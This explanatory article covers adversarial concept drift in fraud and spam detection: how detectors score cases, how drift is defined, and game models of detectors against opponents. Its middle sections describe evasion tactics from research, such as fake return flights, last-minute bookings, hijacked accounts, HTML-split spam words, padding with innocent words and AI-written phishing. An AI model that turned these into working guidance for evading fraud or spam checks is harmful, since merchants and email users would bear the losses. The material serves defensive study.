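# Adversarial concept drift in fraud, spam and abuse detection

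## What is adversarial concept drift?

Adversarial concept drift is a change in the cases reaching a fraud, spam or abuse detector, caused by opponents, the people or groups who adapt their behaviour to get past it. A detector is a learned model, together with any rules around it, that scores payments, messages or accounts. Banks, payment companies, email providers and online platforms all run detectors. The models learn from past cases, so when opponents do something new, those cases no longer resemble the present ones and the detector catches less, although nobody has altered it. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) lists spam filtering, fraud detection, computer intrusion and web search among the fields where this happens.

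### How a detector works

When a shopper enters a card number on an online checkout page, a fraud detector checks the payment before it goes through. The detector turns the payment into features, which are measurable facts such as the amount, the country of the card and the number of payments from the same device that day. A model trained on old payments turns these features into a score. Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* describes Radar, the detector that the payment company offers to merchants. Radar uses hundreds of factors to give each payment a score from 0 to 99. By default, 65 or more means elevated risk and 75 or more means high risk. Radar blocks a payment that scores 92. It allows one that scores 68, though the merchant can have a person review it, and it allows one that scores 23 without further attention. A detector's threshold is the score at which it starts to block or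 flag cases.

Email filters follow the same steps. SpamAssassin, an open-source filter, tests each message against a set of rules and adds up the scores of the rules that apply. Suppose a message advertising pills triggers three rules worth 2.3, 1.9 and 1.2 points. The filter marks it as spam because the total, 5.4, exceeds the default threshold of 5.0. Apache SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores* calls that default "quite aggressive" and suitable for a single user. It recommends a more cautious threshold, such as 8.0 or 10.0, for an internet provider filtering all its customers' mail.

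The caution concerns the two errors a detector can make, which are false positives (legitimate cases it blocks or flags) and misses (fraudulent or abusive cases it lets through). Raising the threshold gives fewer false positives but more misses, and lowering it does the reverse, so an operator can't reduce both without a better model. Recall, the share of fraudulent or abusive cases that the detector catches, measures how well it avoids misses.

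Researchers disagree about whether false positives or misses are worse. In *"In vivo" spam filtering*, Fawcett assumed that losing a legitimate message is about ten times as bad as seeing a piece of spam, but added that only the user really knows the ratio. Wang, Minku and Yao (2017), in *A Systematic Study of Online Class Imbalance Learning with Concept Drift*, treat a miss as the worse error for both spam and fraud. Fawcett's view seems more natural for email, since losing a job offer does more harm than seeing an unwanted advertisement. In payments the two errors are closer in harm, because a false positive costs the shop a sale and a miss can cost it the goods and the money. Stripe sells a setting for this trade-off, ranging from maximum protection to maximum revenue.

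Training a detector or counting its errors requires labels, which are records of what each case really was. In card payments, a main source of labels is the chargeback, the reversal of a payment after the cardholder disputes it. Merchants add labels when they refund a payment and report it as fraudulent, and reviewers add them when they check doubtful cases by hand. Microsoft trains its email filters partly on feedback from administrators and Outlook.com users.

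All of these are proxies for the truth. Some card issuers settle stolen-card cases internally and never report them to the card network, so those frauds produce no chargeback. Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* accordingly lists separate scores for the chance that a payment is fraudulent, ends in a fraudulent dispute or draws an early fraud warning. Labels also arrive after the decision, and this label delay means that a detector always learns from somewhat older data than the data it scores.

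### Concept drift

In the research on changing data, a "concept" is a joint probability distribution, written P(x, y): how often each combination of features x and true answer y occurs. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, define concept drift as any difference in that distribution between two points in time, Pₜ(x, y) ≠ Pᵤ(x, y). The distribution splits in two ways:

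P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

For a payment detector, P(y) gives the fraud rate. P(x) is the mix of all incoming payments, fraudulent and legitimate. P(y | x) is the probability that a payment with given features is fraudulent, which the model estimates. P(x | y) describes what fraudulent payments look like and, separately, what legitimate ones look like.

Any of these distributions can change. Fawcett reports that the share of spam in one man's mail ranged from 32 to 90 per cent within a month, which is a change in P(y). A shop that starts selling in a new country changes P(x). Webb and colleagues use tax law to illustrate a change in P(y | x), since after a reform, the attributes that used to indicate a compliant taxpayer no longer do.

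The parts do not change independently, however. Suppose 100 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent. Fraudsters make 80 of their 100 payments at night, and honest customers make 990 of their 9,900 at night. The probability of fraud is then 80 in 1,070, or 7.5 per cent, for a night payment and 0.2 per cent for a daytime payment. Now the fraudsters switch to daytime and make only 20 payments at night. The fraud rate is still 1 per cent and honest customers behave as before, but the risk of a night payment has dropped to 2 per cent and that of a daytime payment has risen fourfold to 0.9 per cent. An operator who reviews everything above 5 per cent risk should review night payments before the switch but not after it. The share of payments made at night has only fallen from 10.7 to 10.1 per cent, which hardly anyone would notice on a chart of incoming traffic.

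Wang and colleagues use a common distinction between "real" drift, which is a change in P(y | x), and "virtual" drift, which covers the other kinds and leaves the true boundary between the classes where it was. Their example of a pure change in P(x | y) is a spammer who disguises his messages. But if the spam rate and legitimate mail stay fixed, a change in what spam looks like also changes P(spam | x) wherever spam and legitimate mail overlap, and spammers disguise their messages to create that overlap. Wang and colleagues advise against retraining from scratch for virtual drift because old examples may still be valid, but some of those examples are no longer valid when spammers disguise their messages.

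Beyond this one point, researchers use the terms differently. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review, defines concept drift broadly as a change in P(x, y), but notes that other researchers call all such changes "dataset shift" and use "concept shift" for only one type. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) formally defines the three types. In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not. In prior probability shift, P(y) changes but P(x | y) does not. In concept shift, the relation between features and classes changes. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026), a paper on network attacks, distinguishes concept drift from "data drift", in which behaviours stay the same and only their frequency changes.

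Whether a dataset has drifted can depend on the definition of concept drift. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), the fraud rate fell from 4.32 per cent in the first test window to 3.49 and then 3.13, before rising to 3.75 in the fourth. The first two windows held 59,054 cases each, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between them. A model trained on the earlier period did not do significantly worse in any window, and a further test found no change in the relation between features and fraud. The study concludes that there was no concept drift, but a definition that counts any change in P(x, y) would include the change in the fraud rate. Webb and colleagues point out that P(y) cannot change unless P(x) or P(y | x) changes too, so either the mix of payments accounted for the difference or the tests were too weak to detect a small change in the relation. The broader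 definition is safer for detectors, because a change in the fraud rate alone can make a threshold unsuitable.

### What opponents add

Concept drift can have any cause, including seasons, laws and fashions. Adversarial concept drift is the part that opponents cause by responding to the deployed detector. If θₜ is the detector in use at time t, the next distribution of fraud, Pₜ₊₁(x | fraud), depends on θₜ, so a different detector would have led to different fraud.

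Dalvi and colleagues pointed out in 2004 that learning methods built for concept drift allow for data that changes over time, but not for change that is "a function of the classifier itself". They instead modelled the detector and its opponent as players in a game. The omission is serious because confidence in retraining usually rests on the assumption that the data will not change in response to it. A model of shopping habits can catch up because shoppers do not change their habits when the model is updated, whereas opponents respond to each new version of a fraud detector.

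Both kinds of change can appear in the same mailbox. Fawcett recounts that in April 2003 a flood of spam advertised playing cards with the faces of "Iraq's Most Wanted", then subsided. Words that had identified the campaign soon lost most of their value to a filter. In the same years, spammers began to break up telltale words with stray punctuation because filters had started to search for those words. Both episodes changed P(x | spam), but the playing-card spam would have come and gone even without filters.

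Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, distinguish adversarial drift from ordinary drift by three features. Only the malicious class changes, the change depends on the deployed model, and the change is aimed at defeating that model. It depends on the model because attackers first learn about the model by probing, which means sending it test cases to see what it blocks. They then attempt evasion, which means altering a fraudulent or abusive case so that the detector passes it. Sethi and Kantardzic conclude from this dependence that the detector's designer has some control over which drifts will follow.

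### Hard cases

Holiday shopping causes ordinary drift. In December people spend more, buy things they never otherwise buy and send them to other people's addresses. A detector may produce a burst of false positives, but only because the calendar has changed legitimate behavior. Spam is seasonal too. Fawcett found that the word "christmas" surged late in the year in an archive of spam from 2002. Only the malicious class had changed, but this drift was also ordinary, since spammers write about Christmas whether or not anybody filters their messages. A fraudster who saves stolen card numbers for December, when odd purchases stand out less, does cause adversarial drift, because he chooses his timing to defeat the detector.

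**A new payment product.** Suppose a shop begins to accept payment in instalments. Honest customers and fraudsters both try it, and the model's errors rise because it has no past examples of either. None of the three marks of adversarial drift is present yet. Some weeks later, fraudsters discover that the detector scores instalment payments too leniently and switch to them, and all three marks are then present. A chart of losses would show one continuous rise. To separate the two phases, an operator would have to know whether the fraudsters switched because of the weak scoring or because instalments let them steal more goods, and they can easily have both motives.

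Honest users also adapt to detectors. A traveller whose card was refused abroad starts to make a small purchase before each large one, and a newsletter editor stops writing "free" in subject lines. Both are trying to get past the deployed model, but Sethi and Kantardzic's definition excludes these changes because they occur in the legitimate class. Dalvi and colleagues also exclude them, by assuming that the opponent cannot modify innocent cases and that these come from a fixed distribution. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) uses a wider category that includes them. It calls any drift caused by a deployed model's predictions "performative", and all other drift "intrinsic". Adversarial drift is then the hostile part of performative drift. The friendly part also affects detection, because honest customers who learn to look unremarkable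 change the legitimate behaviour that the detector has to distinguish from fraud.

Whether drift is adversarial depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Suppose shop A installs a better fraud detector and the fraudsters move to shop B. This is displacement, a move to another target, channel or kind of crime when somebody defends the first. The fraud rate falls at A, where the detector performs as well as before, so the fraudsters haven't defeated it. The fraud rate rises at B, but B's detector didn't cause the change, and B's operator might reasonably record it as ordinary drift. Now suppose one payment company scores both shops' payments with a single model. The shop is then one of the features, so the same move changes P(x | fraud) in response to the company's own detector. If that detector is weaker on B's customers, the fraudsters have evaded it.

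People sign up for a shop's offers, then tire of them and start to label them as spam. Wang and colleagues give this kind of relabelling as an example of a change in P(y | x). The drift is ordinary, because the sender has done nothing new and nobody is trying to defeat the filter. It still doesn't fit the first mark well, because that mark depends on membership of the malicious class being a fact about the message. This is true of stolen cards, but recipients decide which mail is unwanted, so that class can grow without any sender changing a message.

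### Where the definition strains

Sethi and Kantardzic describe the third mark in two ways that do not quite agree. They write that adversarial drift always targets the deployed classifier, which concerns the attacker's intention, but they also count it as relevant only if performance drops. An attempt at evasion that the detector catches meets the first condition but not the second. Only the result matters to somebody measuring losses, but failed attempts come from the same opponents and may well be the earliest sign of what they will try next.

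In *Approaches to Adversarial Drift*, a set of course slides on a 2013 paper by Alex Kantchelian and others, Baqazi also counts changes intended to make future evasion easier as adversarial drift, even if they gain the opponent nothing today. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) uses "adversarial concept drift" for false data that an attacker injects into the stream, for instance to set off a drift alarm when nothing is really changing. That is better called poisoning, which means planting data or false labels so that the next trained detector is worse, whereas evasion gets past the existing model without changing it.

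Dependence on the deployed model is the most important mark of adversarial drift and the hardest to observe. Establishing it requires knowing what would have happened under a different detector, and an ordinary drift alarm shows only that something changed. Gower-Winter and colleagues tried to test for this dependence by experiment. Their method temporarily replaces the model's predictions with ones assigned by a fixed pattern across the range of a feature. It then swaps the pattern at intervals and checks whether the density of cases follows the swaps. Longer intervals made detection more reliable, but the method raised false alarms in up to 20 per cent of runs without performative drift. The main experiments used simulated streams in which predictions attracted more cases of the same sort, whereas a blocked fraudster tries to avoid being flagged again. To run such a test on live payments,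 an operator would have to refuse legitimate payments and approve fraudulent ones on a schedule.

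## How do fraudsters and spammers adapt to a detector?

Fraudsters and spammers work out what to change from the results of their own attempts, such as whether a shop ships or cancels an order or whether an email arrives, and from what other offenders tell them. They hardly ever see the detector's model or its scores. Hutchings, Pastrana and Clayton, in *Displacing big data*, collected case studies of this in card fraud, account theft, spam and other online crime.

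### How opponents learn what a detector blocks

Many offenders learn by trial and error. They attempt a purchase, see whether it goes through and change something if it doesn't. They can lose a stolen card or an account when an attempt fails, so they also have reason to learn from each other's attempts.

Fraudsters can adapt by learning which of their attempts get caught, as the trade in airline tickets shows. For *Travel fraud* (2018), Alice Hutchings interviewed 13 people from airlines, law enforcement and related organisations, and read 47 discussion threads on an online black market for fraudulently obtained tickets. Some buyers post a review after they fly, and others complain when an airline cancels their booking. The market sometimes bans sellers whose bookings keep failing. Buyers use the reviews to avoid cheats, but sellers can also use them to learn which bookings airlines catch.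 A seller hears about a cancelled ticket by the day of the flight, whereas an airline that missed a fraud may not find out until the chargeback arrives, so sellers can get labels sooner than the detector does.

Offenders also write tutorials. Hutchings and Holt had earlier found some on markets for stolen card data, including one in Russian for people using American cards. According to Hutchings and colleagues, its readers had to make their computer's language, clock and even user name look American. On the ticket market, one member recommended buying from smaller companies, saying they can't afford extra fraud detection.

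Insiders are a third source of knowledge. One forum member noted that a credit reporting agency was hiring data entry staff. Another offered a reward to anyone who could get him the program that cheque-cashing shops used, so that he could work out how it made decisions. These posts are evidence that offenders want insiders, but they don't show that either member found one. The airline industry has certainly had dishonest employees. One of Hutchings's interviewees described staff who took cash from customers and paid for their tickets with stolen cards, but nobody she spoke to knew how common this was.

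Hutchings and colleagues doubt that offenders can always learn enough to defeat a detector. Researchers have evaded spam filters by changing a few words, but only after finding out how the filters worked. Real offenders may be unable to learn as much or run enough tests. A business also knows far more about its customers' behaviour than offenders ever will. For example, a fraudster can set his clock to the cardholder's time zone, but he usually can't see what the cardholder buys in a normal month. This is a good reason to doubt that offenders can reconstruct a model with hundreds of features, but they seldom need to. They can make money from a single kind of purchase if it gets past the detector often enough.

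### Imitating customers

Fraudsters and spammers use what they have learned about a detector to imitate legitimate customers, change the features that gave them away, or move to a target or method that the detector doesn't cover. A single fraud can combine all three.

The tutorials show that offenders recommend imitation, and an experiment by Onaolapo, Mariconti and Stringhini (2016) showed that some practise it. The researchers leaked the passwords of Gmail accounts they controlled and watched what visitors did. Most visitors only looked around. When the leak included the supposed owner's location, some connected from internet addresses near it, and others disguised which browser they were using. This direct observation is stronger evidence than forum advice.

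A fraudster can imitate a customer even better by using the customer's own account. A hijacked account has a genuine history, so features such as its age and past purchases look legitimate. According to Hutchings and colleagues, some thieves sell account passwords on criminal markets, while others post them publicly for free. Many of the passwords work because people reuse them across sites, so a breach at one site exposes their accounts at the others.

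An account that a seller opens and leaves unused for a year has part of the same advantage, since a fraudster can't create a year-old account on the day he needs it. The Gmail experiment doesn't show how large the trade in such accounts is, because it measured what people did with leaked accounts, not sales or prices, and included no accounts that sellers had created themselves.

Thieves who hijack an account often lock the owner out immediately by changing the password and email address. Real owners rarely change these without a reason, so the change is a warning sign. Airlines told Hutchings that a changed email address was the first thing they noticed when somebody took over a frequent-flyer account. A thief who leaves these details alone avoids the warning sign, but the owner can then still log in and discover the theft.

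### The airline-ticket case

Airline tickets suit card thieves because they are valuable and arrive electronically. Krebs on Security (2012), a news site about cybercrime, reported that criminal travel services typically charged 25 to 35 per cent of a ticket's real cost. Sellers risked the airline cancelling the ticket before the customer flew.

Airline ticket fraudsters adapted to detection by booking shortly before departure. An airline that suspects a payment is fraudulent usually has to check with the cardholder's bank, which can take a long time across borders, time zones and languages. The bank has little reason to hurry, because the airline or travel agency generally bears the loss. A last-minute passenger may therefore have landed before anyone confirms the fraud.

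Sellers booked each leg of a trip separately, just before departure, because booking the return flight with the outward one would have given the airline days or weeks to cancel the return ticket. Their customers therefore travelled on one-way tickets, which became a warning sign in fraud detection.

The sellers responded by adding return flights that nobody meant to take. Hutchings and colleagues note that the extra flight costs the traveller nothing, since he is not really paying for either. Someone using a stolen card can therefore add a flight just to look normal, which an honest traveller would rarely do. The lack of a return flight lost much of its value as a warning sign as soon as sellers knew about it.

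Late booking itself is harder for sellers to give up, because it gets their customers onto the plane. But airlines can't simply refuse last-minute bookings, since honest people also fly at short notice, such as to a funeral. Hutchings and colleagues point out that a company may make more money by accepting some fraud than by turning these honest customers away.

Some sellers stopped using stolen cards altogether. As airlines got better at detecting these payments, Hutchings and colleagues write, offenders moved to three other ways of getting tickets:

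- **Loyalty points.** Offenders break into frequent-flyer accounts and spend the points on tickets, which many programmes allow in another person's name.
- **Travel agencies' credentials.** Agencies book through shared reservation networks. Offenders trick staff into revealing their passwords and then issue tickets as if they were the agency, which later receives the bill.
- **Business accounts.** Offenders pose by email as a company that has an account with a travel agency. The agency issues the tickets and invoices the company.

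A detector that scores card payments has nothing to score in these cases. They are examples of displacement, as is the advice to buy from small agencies. Displacement also harms those left unprotected. Hutchings and colleagues report that some small family businesses closed because of repeated fraud. Card fraud had already shifted on a larger scale, from shops to the internet, after banks introduced chip cards.

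Offenders seem to have kept using stolen cards while adding new methods, and to have shifted between them. Krebs on Security reported in 2012 that sellers were already using both stolen cards and the hijacked accounts of travel contractors. In *Travel fraud*, Hutchings describes a group in the Ivory Coast that stole agencies' passwords for six years and apparently stopped in 2014, so it must have started in about 2008. Her interviewees still saw stolen cards more often than, for example, credit accounts opened in false names.

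The study also can't show how much better card checks contributed to the shift. Hutchings called it exploratory and did not try to measure how common each method was. She found many of her interviewees through a single analyst's contacts. Forum posts, interviews and a criminal conviction are good evidence that offenders use these methods. It is plausible that detection drove offenders to use them, but the evidence for this is mainly the opinion of people in the industry.

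### How the content of spam changed

Spam is better documented than fraud because anybody can collect it. Fawcett described how its content had changed by 2003. Early spam had predictable subject lines such as "MAKE MONEY FAST!" and was often addressed to "Undisclosed_recipients", so email programs could recognise it from these headers alone. Filters later began to search the message text too, for fragments such as "viagra" and "click here".

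Besides stray punctuation, spammers used pieces of HTML, the code that formats a web page or email, to break up these words. Email programs don't display HTML comments, so a reader sees a word with a comment in the middle as normal, but a filter that searches the raw text for the word doesn't find it. Some filter developers responded by removing the code before searching and by counting a comment inside a word as further evidence of spam, because honest senders have no reason to put one there.

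Spammers padded their messages with ordinary words to get past other filters, which learned from word statistics. A Bayesian filter estimates how much more common each word is in spam than in legitimate mail, then multiplies these ratios together. Suppose a message contains two words that are each 20 times as common in spam. If spam and legitimate mail are equally frequent, the odds that the message is spam are 20 × 20, or 400 to 1. Now the spammer leaves the advertisement unchanged but adds ten ordinary words, each twice as common in legitimate mail. The odds fall by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to about 0.39 to 1, which is a 28 per cent chance that the message is spam.

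Fawcett found that spammers often added common English words to their messages, placed where readers would hardly notice them. They also added nonsense words, because some filters recognised bulk mail by computing a fingerprint of its text, and a few random words change the fingerprint. Padding makes the whole message more like honest mail, whereas breaking up a word with punctuation only gets it past a list of forbidden words and leaves it looking like nothing in honest mail. Spammers also try to change what filters learn by voting that their own messages are legitimate.

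Spam subjects changed much faster than these techniques. Fawcett counted terms weekly in an archive of 2002 spam and marked a "burst" when a term appeared more than four times in a week and significantly more often than its weekly average. Words from the "Nigerian" money scam, such as "lagos" and "beneficiary", burst together in week 18, while "free" and "click" kept returning all year. A filter trained on one month's spam could therefore be out of date on some subjects by the next month but still work on others.

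To track spammers' techniques over time, Irwin and Friedman, in *Spam Construction Trends*, collected 169,274 spam emails over five years and ran SpamAssassin's tests on each one. Their study repeated and extended earlier work by Pu and Webb, and formally defined the patterns that Pu and Webb had proposed. In extinction, a technique all but disappears from new spam. In co-existence, it persists although filters test for it. The remaining trends are "complex". Co-existence can occur even if spammers adapt to filters, because sending email is cheap and some recipients have weak filters, so an old technique can still be profitable.

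These categories describe what became of a technique, but not how long it took. The method also records the end of a technique better than its beginning, because SpamAssassin has a test for a trick only after somebody has noticed it. *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years*, by Wang, Irani and Pu, uses a much larger archive of 5.1 million messages from 1998 to 2013, and it also describes spam as continually changing in an arms race with filters. That archive ends nine years before ChatGPT made it easy for spammers to rewrite their messages automatically.

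### Spam and phishing written by AI

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can correct a spammer's English or produce many versions of one message. Researchers from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda measured how much malicious email these models write. They ran three AI-text detectors on malicious emails that Barracuda had caught between February 2022 and April 2025.

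Such programs sometimes mistake human writing for AI writing. To measure how often, the researchers used emails from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which people had almost certainly written. Suppose a program flags 1 per cent of these old emails and 40 per cent of new ones. If f is the share of old emails flagged and q the share of new ones, the share of new emails written by AI is at least (q − f) / (1 − f), or 39 per cent in this example. The true share is higher if the program misses some AI-written emails. The calculation assumes that people who write their own spam haven't changed their style since 2022.

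The researchers conservatively estimated that, by April 2025, AI was generating at least 51 per cent of spam. The figure was only about 14 per cent for business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as, say, a manager or supplier to get a payment. Hao, the study's lead author, told Columbia Engineering that attackers mainly used AI to remove typing and grammar mistakes and had not changed their strategies. According to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), attackers also appeared to be testing different wordings to see which got past defences. Spammers had already probed filters this way, but AI makes each variation easier to produce.

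Hao also said that better writing makes spam harder to detect, but these figures can't show whether that is true, because the sample included only emails that Barracuda had caught. AI-written spam's share of all spam sent is higher than 51 per cent if it gets past filters more often than other spam, and lower if it gets past less often.

Laboratory results suggest that rewording spam can defeat a filter that relies on words. In one test, SpamAssassin let through up to 73.7 per cent of spam that a language model had modified, and each email cost 0.17 cents to modify. Replacing words using a dictionary worked at most 0.4 per cent of the time. But filters can also examine the sender and the links, which rewording doesn't change.

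*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) is the largest experiment on personalised phishing, in which fraudulent emails are tailored to each recipient. It found a clear saving in cost and a less certain gain in persuasion. The researchers sent harmless phishing emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. For employees who had information about them online, small language models searched web pages for personal details and wrote a tailored message. A researcher wrote another 100 tailored messages by hand. The remaining employees received a generic email, written by either a person or a model.

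Employees clicked on 24.2 per cent of the emails tailored by hand and 10.0 per cent of those tailored by AI. For generic emails, the rate was 4.1 per cent for those written by a person and 3.7 per cent for those written by AI. Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI tailoring nearly triples the click rate. But the groups were not alike, because only employees with a public profile received tailored emails, while most recipients of generic emails had no such profile. Among the few hundred people with a public profile who got a generic email, between 5.6 and 7.6 per cent clicked on the AI-written version, depending on how much information about them was online. Compared with those rates, AI tailoring raised clicks by about half. These comparison groups had only about 100 people each, so the true gain could be rather larger or smaller.

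The saving is much clearer. The researcher needed about seven minutes per email, while the models took 45 seconds on one graphics processor and cost less than three cents, or roughly 30 cents per click. Czybik and colleagues used small models that an attacker could run privately, and they expect stronger models to do better.

The experiment gives only indirect evidence about filters, because the university had exempted the sending server from its spam filter so that the emails would arrive. When the researchers did expose their emails to the university's commercial filtering systems, the systems flagged 1 of 3,949. Czybik and colleagues attribute this to the emails reading like ordinary human writing, and they consider phishing written by people just as hard to recognise. The result therefore shows that the systems missed tailored phishing, but it doesn't show that AI authorship helped the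 emails avoid detection. The researchers add that a filter could have caught the campaign by its repeated sender names.

*Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) reports better results for AI as a writer. Fully automated emails and those written by human experts both succeeded 54 per cent of the time, and AI emails with human help succeeded 56 per cent of the time. However, its full text, *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate*, reports only 101 participants across four kinds of email. With about 25 people in each group, chance alone could move a result by nearly 20 percentage points either way. Human experts could therefore still be considerably better than AI, as they were at the German university.

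The same study tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, as a detector. It classified 97.25 per cent of 381 emails correctly, with no false positives. The university's filters did far worse, but on different emails, and the sample of 381 is small. Even if all 381 had been legitimate, finding no false positives would be compatible with a true false-positive rate of nearly 0.8 per cent, or nearly 8,000 lost messages in every million legitimate ones.

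The study also estimates that automation makes large phishing campaigns up to 50 times as profitable. Profits can rise even if the emails are no better, because at three cents an email, an attacker can write to thousands of people who would not have been worth the cost of researching by hand.

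## What do game models predict about a detector and its opponent?

Game models predict that opponents disguise a case only when they gain more from the disguise than they lose by it. They also predict that a detector can recover much of its lost recall by anticipating the disguise, and that repeated retraining may cycle instead of settling. A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and what each gains from every combination of actions. The usual players are an operator, who chooses a detector, and an opponent, who chooses how to change fraudulent cases. The predictions depend heavily on what each player is assumed to know.

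### When a disguise pays

Dalvi and colleagues, who knew of no earlier systematic treatment, gave their operator a naive Bayes filter, the kind that multiplies word ratios. Their version adds the logarithms of the ratios instead, so each feature contributes:

LO(xᵢ) = ln [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legitimate)]

A word that is twice as common in legitimate mail as in spam contributes −0.69, the natural logarithm of one half, to a message's total. The function gap(x) is the amount by which that total exceeds the threshold.

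The spammer can change feature i from xᵢ to xᵢ′ at a cost Wᵢ(xᵢ, xᵢ′). Much of this cost may be lost sales, since a message that no longer describes the product sells nothing. He looks for the cheapest set of changes that gets the message through:

minimise Σ Wᵢ(xᵢ, xᵢ′), subject to Σ [LO(xᵢ) − LO(xᵢ′)] ≥ gap(x)

The spammer changes a message only if the total cost of the changes is less than ΔU, the difference in value to him between a delivered message and a blocked one.

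Suppose a message scores 3.5 above the threshold and each added innocent word lowers the score by 1.2. The spammer needs three words to get it through, because two lower the score by only 2.4 and three lower it by 3.6. If each word costs 1 and getting through is worth 20, the disguise costs 3 and leaves him 17 better off. If each word costs 8, the disguise costs 24, so he doesn't use it. Even at a cost of 1 per word, he can't profitably disguise a message that scores more than 24 above the threshold, because he would need more than 20 words.

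In this example, every word has the same cost and effect. When these differ, finding the lowest-cost combination is a version of the knapsack problem, for which nobody knows a fast exact method. This gives little protection in practice, because Dalvi and colleagues computed a near-exact answer by rounding the scores. It took about half a second per email in their slowest test and under 5 milliseconds in the others.

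### Anticipating the disguise

An operator who knows how the spammer chooses can work backwards. For each incoming message x′, the filter has to consider every spam message x that the spammer would have turned into x′:

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over all x that end up as x′

Suppose a certain combination of words appears in 10 of every 1,000 legitimate messages and, before any tampering, in 2 of every 1,000 spam messages. If spam and legitimate mail are equally common, an ordinary filter gives a message with this combination a 2 in 12, or 17 per cent, chance of being spam. If padding with innocent words would give another 98 of the 1,000 spam messages this combination, the chance becomes 100 in 110, or 91 per cent, and the padding no longer helps the spammer.

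Dalvi and colleagues tested this reply on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. They scored a correct decision as 1, a miss as −1 and a false positive as −10, so the filter should block a message only when the odds of spam exceed 5.5 to 1. The simulated spammer gained 20 for getting a message through. In one scenario he lost 1 for each word he added, and in another the loss depended on the number of characters he added. In the third he lost 1 for each word he replaced with a synonym from WordNet, a database of related words.

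| Tampering | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the filter that anticipated tampering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | – |
| Added words, cost per word | 481 | 93 |
| Added words, cost per character | 477 | 94 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 164 |

When the spammer added words, the ordinary filter's recall fell from 80 per cent to zero, while the filter that anticipated the spammer had a recall of 80 per cent. When the spammer used synonyms, the ordinary filter's recall was 15 per cent and the anticipating filter's was 66 per cent. The ordinary filter also had two false positives, while the anticipating filter had none when the spammer added words. Dalvi and colleagues explain that a spammer who uses a disguise is unlikely to send the original version, so a legitimate message that resembles undisguised spam becomes less suspicious.

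Adding words was a realistic attack, since Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* lists such padding among spammers' most common techniques. But the conditions strongly favoured the defender. The filter was given the spammer's exact costs and gains, and the spammer believed that he faced an ordinary filter. A spammer who suspected otherwise could add more words than he needed, or choose less obvious ones, and the filter would then correct for the wrong changes. The result is therefore an upper limit on how much anticipation can help against this kind of tampering.

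### Why repeated play never settled

Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds. After each round, the spammer learned a new naive Bayes model from the filter's decisions and chose words to defeat it. The operator then adapted to those words. When the spammer could only add words, the filter's average utility alternated between two values.

This happened because the value of the innocent words kept changing. Suppose "syntax" is one of the most innocent words on the linguistics list. In the first round, the spammer puts it in his messages. The next model learns from those messages that "syntax" is common in spam, so he switches to other words. "Syntax" then appears only in legitimate mail again, so the following model treats it as innocent, and he goes back to it. Neither side gets ahead for good because each responds correctly to the other's previous move.

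The oscillation depends partly on the set-up, because each new model was trained only on the latest round of messages and lost the ability to detect the earlier trick as soon as the spammer dropped it. An operator who kept older spam in the training data would probably reduce the swings but react more slowly to new tricks. The anticipating filter still did better than plain naive Bayes in every round.

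Researchers have used other models to study whether the two sides could reach an equilibrium, in which neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. Dalvi and colleagues proved that an equilibrium always exists in a simple version of their game, where each change either carries a penalty of one unit or is impossible. Calculating it requires the probability of every possible message, which neither side knows.

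In *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton looked for the end state directly. In their model, the opponent moves first by choosing how to transform the bad cases, and the operator then fits the best detector for the result. The opponent earns 1 for each bad case that gets through, minus a penalty *a* for each unit of change he made to it.

In one simulation where misses and false positives were equally bad for the operator, the opponent earned 0.19 per bad case without disguise and 0.50 with penalty-free disguise. A penalty of only 0.2 for disguise reduced this to 0.20, removing almost all the benefit. When a false positive was ten times as bad for the operator as a miss, the opponent earned 0.61 without disguise and 0.98 with penalty-free disguise. Opponents therefore get most of their possible gain without adapting when the operator is very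 reluctant to block honest people.

These figures come from artificial data with six features, and the search covered only a limited range of disguises, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size. The model also implies that an operator should prefer features that are costly for opponents to change.

### An opponent who has to learn by probing

The spammer in Dalvi's game knows every parameter of the filter. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning* (2005), considered this unrealistic and assumed that the attacker knows less. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and can send test messages to see which ones pass. They call a type of filter learnable if such an attacker can always find a passing message that serves his purpose almost as well as the best one, using a number of tests that grows no faster than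 a fixed power of the number of features.

They proved two results for linear filters, which add up weighted features as naive Bayes does. If features vary continuously and the effort of changing each is proportional to the change, the attacker can get as close to the easiest disguise as he likes, because that disguise changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of effort, and he can find it by testing each feature separately. If features are only present or absent, like words, he can always find a disguise that takes at most twice the minimum effort. The proof starts from the passing message and removes or combines its differences from the blocked one until it can do neither. The remaining differences must then fall within that limit.

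A fixed power of the number of features can still be enormous (250,000 squared is 62.5 billion), so the theorem alone doesn't show that the attack is practical. Lowd and Meek therefore also tested the method on two types of filter with more than 250,000 features, trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. They judged the number of tests the attacker needed reasonable, and an attacker who tried only a much smaller list of words did almost as well.

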